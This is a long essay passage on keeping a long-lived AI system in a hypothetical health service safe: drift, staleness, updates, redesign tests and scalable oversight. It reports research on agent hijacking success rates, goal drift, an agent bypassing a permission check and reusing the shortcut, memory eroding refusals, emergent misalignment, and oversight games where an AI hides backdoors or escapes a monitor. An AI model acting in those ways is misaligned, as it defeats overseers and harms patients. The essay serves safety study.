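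Suppose that in year 120 parliament decides an assistant's answer is valid consent. A system with the strict rule still wakes patients whom the law would let it treat at once, and a few die because of the delay. A system with the loose rule now complies with the law, but only by luck. The overseers could hold the system to what the founders meant or to what the law now means, and reasonable people will disagree about which is faithful. A corrigible system would ask the overseers, but only if it recognised that the case was doubtful. A system that classifies the assistant's yes as ordinary consent has no reason to ask.

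The same problem could arise with "person" if the service had to decide whether a detailed computer simulation of a dead patient's brain may refuse deletion. Peter de Blanc (2011) called the general problem an ontological crisis, in which a goal defined in terms of one picture of the world loses its definite meaning when a better picture replaces it.

Staleness can already be measured to a modest extent in medicine, where the accepted answer to a question can change while its wording stays the same. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of how language models handle changing statute law, describes a set of medical questions of this kind. Eight major models did much worse on questions that needed the current verdict, often giving the old one because their training text contained so much of the older literature. The study also describes earlier work that found both "nostalgia bias", where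 models do better on older data, and "neophilia bias", where they put too much weight on recent information. Telling an old system to trust whatever is newest would therefore not be a safe fix.

### Attackers and a target that stays still

Attackers choose which cases they send to the service, while most ordinary cases arrive by chance. Someone who wants a scarce drug, or wants the hospitals to fail during a war, can try one approach after another until something works.

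In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, measured how often attackers could divert an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its user's task to a harmful one. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11 percent of the time. After the institute's testers developed new attacks against the same agent, the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate, from 57 percent for one attempt to 80 percent for twenty-five. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, at least one of the twenty-five would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

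In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

These results came from months of work, so they can't show how fast a system weakens over decades. But they do show that a good score against last year's attacks is poor evidence about next year's. The danger also grows because an attack that works once on an unchanging system will, apart from chance variation, keep working, so the list of working attacks can only get longer. Maintainers of ordinary software close each hole as someone finds it, so an old program can become safer with age. A frozen AI system can't be repaired this way, and becomes safer only if its operators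 can block attacks from outside, for instance with a filter on incoming messages. Attackers will also have newer AI systems to help them.

### Memory and long context

Most systems that do long work keep a context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including the record of the work so far. Many also keep a store of notes. The weights stay fixed, but each output depends on more and more accumulated history. Suppose the health system notes in year 3 that families on one ward usually withdraw their objections within an hour. Later it begins preparing patients for surgery before the hour is up, and it adds a note that this saves time. By year 10 it no longer waits for families to withdraw their objections, though no single note was outrageous.

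*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents kept to a goal under pressure from competing goals as their record of work grew. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more as they became more likely to repeat patterns already in their context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models mostly resisted this pressure, but often drifted when they took over the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

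Length alone may not be the cause. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business for long periods. Every model had some runs that went badly off course, but these breakdowns had no clear link to when the model's context filled up. All these experiments are also tiny next to a century of service, since a national health system would get through 100,000 tokens in moments.

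When a model's context fills up, developers often have the model summarize it and continue from the summary. In a 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent went through several such summaries and kept pursuing goals it should not have had, possibly because each summary carried mistaken assumptions into the next stretch of work.

Copies of a system can also influence one another. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a bad disposition might be too rare for tests before launch to reveal, then spread during deployment through shared code, memory files or public posts. It cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. Redwood Research considers such spread the most plausible near-term route to AI systems that consistently work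 against their overseers. It thinks this is quite unlikely for now, because current models are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning, but expects the risk to grow as developers let systems keep more of their history.

A long clean record only partly answers this worry. Redwood Research finds the argument from a clean record weak for a line of ever more capable models, since each new model is a new case. The argument is stronger for an incumbent with fixed weights, whose abilities stay the same, although its memory in year 50 will be very different from its memory in year 5.

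### Resets, fresh copies, votes and filters

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest ways for an institution to keep its goals stable even if individual AI systems sometimes drift. Their proposals suit an institution mainly concerned with preventing change, but the health service also has to worry about failing to change.

The simplest remedy is to reset the system often to a well-tested state. A nightly reset would erase the notes that taught the system to ignore objections, but also useful lessons such as which patients react badly to a drug. The operators could have it reread those facts from the records every morning, but it would then reread any misleading record too. For work that needs long experience, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having AI systems with less context supervise and frequently retest the system. They accept that these supervisors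 may not be able to judge every action, though they could still prevent catastrophic ones. A reset does not help the system handle a kidney that did not exist when the engineers saved the state, and it leaves the system just as vulnerable to known attacks.

For novel or high-stakes decisions, the institution can also start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to judge the case, and ask what to do. Because the briefing could steer the answer, the institution starts several copies and briefs them differently. Some of the copies can advise on how to brief the others, and then they all discuss the decision. This might catch the change in the handling of objections, since a copy from year 1 would presumably disapprove of it strongly.

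Drift is hard to tell from learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs of drift. The experienced system may want things that plainly contradict values the original stated unambiguously. A less informed copy, given a fair summary, may be confident that the experienced system has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the experienced system's verdict may depend on something irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

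An older copy needs a longer briefing, though. A few pages might be enough in year 5, but in year 200 the copy must learn two centuries of law and medicine before it can understand the question, and by then it may resemble the system it was supposed to check. A copy from year 1 also has only the abilities of year 1. In the case of the sleeping patient whose assistant says yes, the copies can usefully show how the original would have applied the concept, but not whether that is still right. If the copies can't agree, *AGI and Lock-in* recommends an option that is worse than the best but certain not to be catastrophic, which here probably means waking the patient.

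An institution can have many copies of a system, each with a slightly different background, judge a case independently and then follow the majority. If each of five copies errs in 10 percent of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority errs in under 1 percent. But if 8 of those 10 points come from cases that every copy gets wrong because all of them learned the same outdated concept, the majority still errs in about 8 percent of cases, while using five times as much computation. Voting removes random errors, including random drift, but staleness mostly produces errors that the copies share. An attack that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others.

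The last remedy is to restrict inputs. An institution very afraid of drift could keep its systems away from arguments or information that tend to unsettle them, using simpler AI systems to recognise the dangerous material. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy. Filtering makes the service harder to attack and its memory harder to corrupt. But a hospital can't turn away patients because they have newer kinds of organs, and somebody else has to handle every case the filter blocks. The filter also goes out of date. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that these methods would suppress even changes that most people, after reflection, would want an institution to make, and that frequent resets might wrong the AI systems if their interests matter morally.

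| Remedy | Main cost | Staleness it reduces | Staleness it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Lost experience | Drift through memory | New cases, changed concepts, repeat attacks, lag |
| Fresh copies | Briefings that grow with age | Drift through memory, unnoticed changes of interpretation | Changed facts and law, lag |
| Majority votes | Several times the computing | Random errors and random drift | Errors that all copies share, lag |
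| Restricted inputs | Refused cases, lost knowledge | Attacks, drift through memory | New cases, changed concepts, lag |

All four help a system stay as it was. Handling new cases and changed concepts requires adding something new to the system or its surroundings, which is what a patch does. Patches may achieve little on their own. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), training six small models further on newer text raised their scores on questions about still later events by an average of only 0.028, from around 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and one model did not improve.

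### A hazard that rises with age

To compare ageing with redesign, the overseers need to express ageing as a risk. Let h(a) be the hazard at age a, the chance per year that a system of that age fails beyond repair. Adding up the hazard from launch to age T gives the accumulated hazard H(T), and the chance that the system has failed by then is 1 − e^(−H(T)).

Three simple shapes for h(a) behave very differently, even when all start at the invented 0.1 percent a year from the earlier example of an ageing system. A constant hazard stays at that rate, so H(T) = 0.001T. A linear hazard rises by 0.01 percentage points each year, so H(T) = 0.001T + 0.00005T². An accelerating hazard doubles every twenty years, so H(T) is about 0.029 × (2^(T/20) − 1).

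| Chance of lasting failure by age | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 26% |
| Linear hazard | 1.5% | 16% | 45% | 99% |
| Accelerating hazard | 1.2% | 13% | 59% | almost 100% |

After ten years, all three systems have a failure chance between 1 and 1.5 percent, and the accelerating hazard even looks milder than the linear one. Ten years without a failure in the first system would therefore hardly help the overseers tell which curve it follows, though by year 100 the difference between the curves matters a great deal.

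If the hazard is constant, ageing is no reason to redesign, since a new system is as dangerous per year as an old one. A redesign can remove only the hazard that has built up with age, so the best interval between redesigns depends on how fast the hazard grows. A new system may even be more dangerous for its first few years, until its operators find the faults that testing missed.

The evidence is not enough to tell which hazard shape is right. Excess loss grows smoothly with the gap between training and use, which fits a linear hazard better than a sudden jump. But predicting text less well is very different from causing a disaster in a hospital, and the measurements cover years rather than centuries. The share of unfamiliar cases also cannot rise forever. In the example where it rises by half a percentage point a year, every case is unfamiliar by year 200, and the error rate then stays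 at one in twenty.

There is better reason to expect the hazard to accelerate when a disaster requires two failures at once. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of some class of cases at age 10 and in 5 percent at age 50, and that the software checking its decisions is just as old and misses mistakes at the same rates. The chance that a mistake gets through rises from one in 10,000 to one in 400, a twenty-five-fold increase, although each error rate rose only fivefold. Attackers with steadily better AI would also make the hazard accelerate. Changed concepts probably make it jump instead, since a new law or technology can suddenly make a rule obsolete. The hazard from memory depends more on the time since the last reset than on the age of the weights.

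### Capability lag

Capability lag can grow even if patients, laws and attackers all stay the same, because rival systems improve. How fast it grows depends on the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures that pace with an index that combines many capability tests. The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. Epoch estimates that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

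METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) used METR's January 2026 update to calculate that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on METR's earlier estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that it was doubling roughly every four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

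The most direct evidence that AI now speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks' work with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

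METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Most of that gain came from AI models assisting human researchers, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

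The number should be treated cautiously. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on other tasks. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they should. Employees' estimates were far higher, at around twelve times their normal productivity, but METR gave these very little weight. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

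The evidence for a faster pace also depends on models that the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still claim that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump, but could not claim this if they also counted unreleased models. If the health service compared its system only with products on sale, it would therefore underestimate how far its system was behind the best ones.

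None of these rates can hold over the timescale of the health service. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow about a billionfold in ten years, from one hour to more than 100,000 years. So the current figures describe the next few years at best. Even so, a fifty-year interval between redesigns, which sounds cautious if the concern is drift, could leave the service very far behind if rapid progress continued for even a few years.

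This lag does harm only to the extent that a task requires more ability than the unchanged system has. Allocating beds among a stable number of wards may take no more ability in year 100 than in year 1, even if a newer system could do it in a thousandth of the time. Defending the service's computers takes more ability as the best attackers improve. Planning for epidemics could also take more ability if rivals use AI to design pathogens. In price negotiations with drug companies, the service needs to match whatever systems the companies use.

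Competition makes this worse for careful institutions. Rivals that care little whether each successor keeps its predecessor's values can redesign more often, because they spend less on checking. If frequent redesign makes systems more capable, a careful institution's service will tend to fall furthest behind those of its least careful rivals.

The lag stops growing if technology reaches a plateau. *AGI and Lock-in* uses Bostrom's term "technological maturity" for the point at which people have invented all major technologies. If this happened in year 60, a system from year 50 would stay ten years of progress behind unless it was redesigned. One redesign after year 60 would remove the lag permanently, so the overseers would need a different reason to redesign it again.

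A plateau would also slow the arrival of new kinds of patient, since many of them come from new technology. But parliament could still change family law, language and customs could still shift, and attackers could keep looking for weaknesses in an unchanged system.

Nobody knows when a plateau might come. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a particular kind of training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In its November assessment, METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about them several times during the work. Neither forecast reaches beyond a few years, so the overseers cannot plan on a plateau in year 60 or year 200.

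Even without a plateau, the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could ignore much of its lag, since it has no rivals. But the essay notes that an aligned AI system may be unable to police a much more capable one, because it may not understand what the other is doing. The institution might therefore have to stay at the cutting edge, possibly by forbidding anything better. It would also need enough ability to handle problems that don't come from rivals, such as a new natural disease.

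The health service's lag would grow more slowly if its rivals agreed to slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. Such delays are short, and one company's delay does little to help a service whose neighbours buy from another company.

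## Updating an old system without replacing it

The overseers might hope to avoid both value drift and staleness by updating the system's knowledge and abilities without changing its dispositions. One system could then serve for 300 years without a redesign. This is most realistic for updates outside the weights, such as new documents, because operators can inspect and remove them. But those updates leave most of the old system's limits in place. Updates to the weights can remove more of those limits, but they can also change the system's values.

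### From new documents to constant training

The shallowest update is retrieval. Operators keep a library of current documents, and a search program finds the ones relevant to each case for the system to read before it answers. When parliament repeals the next-of-kin law in year 50, a clerk replaces one file and the system has the new law the next morning. Retrieval updates the system's facts but does little to change its concepts, so a system that learned the loose rule for consent will interpret a new consent law loosely. Retrieval itself introduces little drift, but anyone who can edit the library can steer the system.

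New tools improve an old system's skills. With a newer drug-design program, the system can finish in an hour what used to take it a week. Its judgement about when to call the program and when to doubt the result does not change, because its weights are the same. A simple tool such as a dose calculator adds almost no drift, but if the tool is a much more capable AI system, the old one ends up approving designs it cannot check, and the tool's values may matter more than its own.

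A long-term memory gives the system information that no library holds, such as which wards run short of nurses in August. It does not prepare the system for cases the service has never had, and the notes stored in it can gradually change how the system behaves.

Engineers can also train a specialist module for one kind of work, such as transplants of laboratory-grown kidneys, and have the main system send it the relevant cases. The module's skill in its field is current, but the main system's general judgement stays out of date, including its judgement of which cases to send. Each module also acquires its own dispositions in training, so adding one is like a small redesign limited to one kind of work.

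Engineers can edit a model's weights directly by finding where it stores a particular fact and changing it there, as Kevin Meng and colleagues did in 2022 with facts such as a landmark's location. An edit updates that one fact but often not what follows from it, so the system may state a new next-of-kin law correctly and still reason from the old one. Keeping up with a century of changes in the law would also take a great many edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that a long run of edits made a model forget gradually at first, then abruptly and catastrophically.

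Fine-tuning trains the system a little more on recent data. It can update many facts at once and perhaps some concepts, though the small models in the earlier experiment improved only slightly on later events. It leaves the system's general ability roughly unchanged. The drift it causes is hard to predict, because training adjusts weights that also serve other purposes.

Continual learning, in which the system's weights keep changing as it works, updates the most. It updates even the system's response to new kinds of patient, and leaves out of date only what the architecture cannot learn. But the overseers have no fixed version to test, because the system changes from day to day. Continual learning can also erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gong and colleagues point out that forgetting a skill does not necessarily make a system less safe, so the overseers would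 have to track safety separately.

### Small changes with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones, so the service can't assume that updating its transplant knowledge will leave its respect for refusals intact. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

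In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was the same. The first model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from its user.

Later researchers produced the effect in three families of open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to the review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). A single rank-1 adapter could be enough. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that are trained and added to the original weights, which stay unchanged, and rank 1 is the smallest kind. For a block of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 numbers to train, compared with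 25 million in full training.

The damage can also be hard to repair. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then shifted the damaged model's internal activity in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model. One of their two methods raised the honesty score to 79.4 percent but left 24.2 percent of answers misaligned, so overseers who checked only honesty would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

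Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment, but the effect is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task as well with less broad damage. The model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Engineers might use this to guess which behaviours a patch will disturb before they apply it.

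These experiments all used bad training data, whereas the health service would use good data. The control experiment with the security class suggests that this difference matters to some extent, but Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Good data are also hard to recognise. Suppose an epidemic in year 60 forces doctors to discharge patients early and override some refusals under emergency powers. Records from that year are accurate, lawful and full of current medicine. A model fine-tuned on them might learn the new medicine, or it might learn that refusals can be overridden when beds are short.

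Engineers can reduce the danger by penalising any change in the model's answers to unrelated questions while it learns the new material. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work from 2026 on such a penalty. This is close to what the service needs, but the penalty protects only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to include.

### Habits acquired through memory

Such changes can happen even when the weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues let a coding agent accumulate a memory of its own past work, then gave it requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from about 99 percent to about 54 percent with its weights unchanged, probably because a memory of completed tasks contains many examples of going ahead and few of stopping.

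Gong and colleagues describe how one incident can become a habit. A coding agent bypasses a permission check to fix a bug, gets a high score for the fix, and stores the method as a reusable skill. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks, without the circumstances that might have excused it, and a model trained on those tasks may inherit the shortcut. Once it has, deleting the original record no longer removes the habit. In the health service, a note might similarly record that staff moved a patient before the family agreed, but omit that the patient had signed a form asking for this.

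One benchmark links false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. This failure is particularly awkward for a corrigible system, which may sincerely believe that its overseers approved what it is doing. One proposed defence, MemTX, separates storing an item in memory from accepting it as true, and records where the item came from. The system could then check a supposed permission against the overseers' own log.

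Memories of success do not guarantee better work either. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which accumulated skills impaired a system's performance, and another in which the scores used to accept or reject updates rose while an outside measure of correctness fell. A system allowed to judge its own updates may therefore approve a long series of them while its work gets worse.

### What medical regulators have learned about updates

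Regulators of medical AI already face a smaller version of this problem. Hospitals use AI software to read scans or predict complications, and for years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only locked algorithms, which do not change after approval. Their predictions can become less accurate over time. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models that predict sudden kidney damage in hospital patients and tested them, unchanged, on nine years of later admissions. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Doctors who acted on these estimates would have given more and more patients unnecessary precautions.

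Repeated updates can gradually make software worse, even if each one causes only a small, acceptable loss. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to study this danger, known in drug trials as bio-creep. A new drug with milder side effects may be worth approving even if it works slightly less well, so regulators set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will tolerate. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a drug that cures 78 percent of patients can replace one that cures 80 percent. If the next drug is compared only with the 78 percent drug, one that cures 76 percent can replace it, and so on.

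Feng and colleagues simulated software that predicts whether patients have a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept submitting versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the submitted versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better.

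| Approval policy | Updates approved, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Updates approved, rise and fall | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 |

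Under steady decline, comparing each update only with the latest approved version let sensitivity fall from 0.788 to 0.715, so the software missed 73 more of every thousand sick patients. Every comparison used the same 5-point margin, but the baseline changed with each approved update. Specificity fell almost as far, from 0.787 to 0.719. These figures are averages over fifty runs.

Comparing updates with the first version prevents this but fails once the software has improved, because an update much worse than its predecessor can still beat the original. In the rise-and-fall simulation, this policy approved about 42 updates and ended 5 points below the better policies. The policy that worked in both simulations required an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of fifteen rounds, much as an error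 budget limits the total risk across redesigns.

That protection depends on the versions keeping roughly the same ranking over time. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking flip back and forth, bad updates looked good at particular moments, and the budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, against 0.773 for the version that was never updated. This is discouraging for the health service, since changes in patients and practice are the reason to update. Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy they studied could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggested that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

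The FDA can authorise changes to a device in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's system evaluates a device at one point in time and is designed for devices that stay largely unchanged. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since a 2022 law, however, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final since August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

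The December 2024 version of the guidance covers both updates that people install and updates that the software makes automatically. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. The guidance also partly protects against bio-creep. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a moderate-risk device by comparing it with an older device that has a plan, it must use the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a new submission, that version can serve as the comparison. The reference point therefore still moves, though less often than in the worst simulation.

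Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4 percent) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not say why more manufacturers had not used the plans.

A change plan suits the health service for foreseeable changes, such as next year's drug prices or an annual retraining on new scans. But nobody in year 1 could have written the tests for laboratory-grown kidneys, so a plan would need regular renewal. At each renewal, the overseers would have to judge how far the system had already moved from the one they first approved.

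### When a run of patches amounts to a redesign

Without a rule for when updates amount to a redesign, a service could patch its system every month for a century and report that it had never redesigned it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a numerical rule for a related question under the EU's AI Act. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that this rule does not apply to the model's own developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model's life.

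This rule decides who has legal duties, and it would work badly as a test of drift. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples took a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The rule also would not cover the health service's builders, because they are patching their own system. The Commission's underlying standard, a "significant change" in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, comes closer. But regulators are to apply it case by case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

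Redesign is dangerous because engineers have to instil the system's values again, so a better test is whether the evidence about values from the last full review still applies to the system in service. If it doesn't, the patches made since that review together amount to a redesign. Overseers can check this by storing the last fully reviewed version and comparing the current system with it in two ways.

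The first comparison measures undeclared change. Before each patch, the builders declare which decisions it should alter, as a manufacturer does in a change plan. The overseers then run the stored version and the current one on the same protected cases. People outside the building team wrote these cases, which cover refusals of treatment, consent, shutdown orders and similar matters. If the undeclared differences exceed a limit fixed at the last full review, the run of patches counts as a redesign. The limit applies to the total since that review, not to each patch separately, which protects against bio-creep.

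The second comparison measures dependence on newly trained parts. Operators take a copy of the current system, switch off every module, adapter and weight change made since the review, and leave the new documents and tools in place. The documents stay because replacing a statute in the library does not require anyone to instil values. If the copy handles fewer than half of the service's ordinary cases acceptably, most of the work depends on parts that acquired their values after the review, and the run counts as a redesign even if no protected behaviour has changed. The threshold of half is a judgement, and a cautious body might choose a third.

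Suppose the overseers complete a full review in year 40, and the reviewed system wrongly overrides the patient in 10 of 10,000 protected cases about refusals. The builders then install one patch a year. Each is mostly sound but adds 4 wrongful overrides per 10,000 cases. Testing each patch against its predecessor would show almost nothing, because chance alone can shift the count by about 5. But after eight patches, the system makes about 42 wrongful overrides, compared with 10 for the stored year-40 version. If the limit is 30 extra overrides, the patches together count as a redesign in about year 48.

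In another scenario, the builders leave refusals untouched but add modules for transplants, cancer and epidemic planning, carefully testing each one separately. By year 55, the copy without these modules can handle only 45 percent of ordinary cases. Comparing the protected cases reveals no problem, but the overseers should still treat the system as a successor. A full review would need to test the modules together.

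After a positive result, the overseers can remove patches until the system is back within the limits, or give it the full review that a successor would get, instead of discarding it. The FDA applies a milder form of the same principle to software changes. In slides on the subject, it tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and to assess changes both separately and together.

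The test's protected cases lose their value if the builders see them or the system learns to recognise them, so the overseers need a fresh supply. The cases also go out of date as the law changes, and somebody must rewrite the answers without simply adopting the current system's view. A fault that both versions share will not show up in the comparison.

The test should make the count of redesigns more accurate. In the refusals example, a service that planned one redesign every fifty years but patched its system annually would reach the limit about every eight years. Unless it removed patches, it would go through about six redesigns in each planned interval.

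## Why fewer redesigns tend to be larger ones

A redesign is probably riskier after a longer wait, which weakens the case for capping the number of redesigns. After eight years, the health service's builders will probably offer a somewhat better version of a familiar kind of system, but after eighty they may offer one with a different architecture and far greater abilities. The incumbent, which helps the overseers check its successor, could follow most of the first system's reasoning about a new drug. With the second, it might be able to check only whether the patients got better.

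### The skill gap between overseer and overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight fails as the capability gap between an AI system and its overseer widens. Scalable oversight means using people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger AI systems. The researchers treated it as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which is usually stronger and tries to get away with it.

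They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24 percent of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers compared the two. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, and calculated a separate rating for each game from wins and losses. They assumed that a game rating stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then flattens once extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game fitted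 this pattern. They then ran four games closer to real oversight.

| Game | Guard | Houdini | Estimated success across a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers who vote out suspects | One secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge choosing the correct side | Two debaters arguing opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looking for hidden behaviour | A programmer who hides some in working code | 10.0% |
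| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | An AI trying to escape | 9.4% |

The success rates assume the best number of intermediate steps. Debate's 51.7 percent is almost no oversight, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate looks by far the safest only in comparison with the other rates.

In the games Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did hardly better than weaker ones, while stronger Guards clearly improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, but only because more of their altered programs worked. Working backdoors were no harder to spot when a stronger model had written them.

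The 400-point figures need some caution. The fourteen models spanned 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the researchers extended their fitted lines beyond the range they had tested. They also instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, so the figures assume a hostile successor. If a Guard would lose to a hostile successor 24 percent of the time and one successor in ten is hostile, the risk from this source is 2.4 percent. Finally, a model that tells a narrator how it would escape may be unable to carry out the escape.

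### How many steps to take

Overseers can narrow the capability gap by using intermediate systems. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and it works only if every check succeeds.

In their simplest case, both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. Let G be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and A the Guard's rating lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that every step succeeds is (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))^(−n). Suppose G is 1,000 and A is 600.

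| Steps | Size of each step | Chance that one step fails | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 points | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 500 points | 36% | 41% |
| 6 | 167 points | 7.6% | 62% |
| 20 | 50 points | 4.0% | 44% |
| 50 | 20 points | 3.4% | 17% |

Six steps is best. Adding more barely reduces the risk of each one, because even a Houdini no more capable than the Guard wins 3.1 percent of the time, and the overseers run that risk again at every step.

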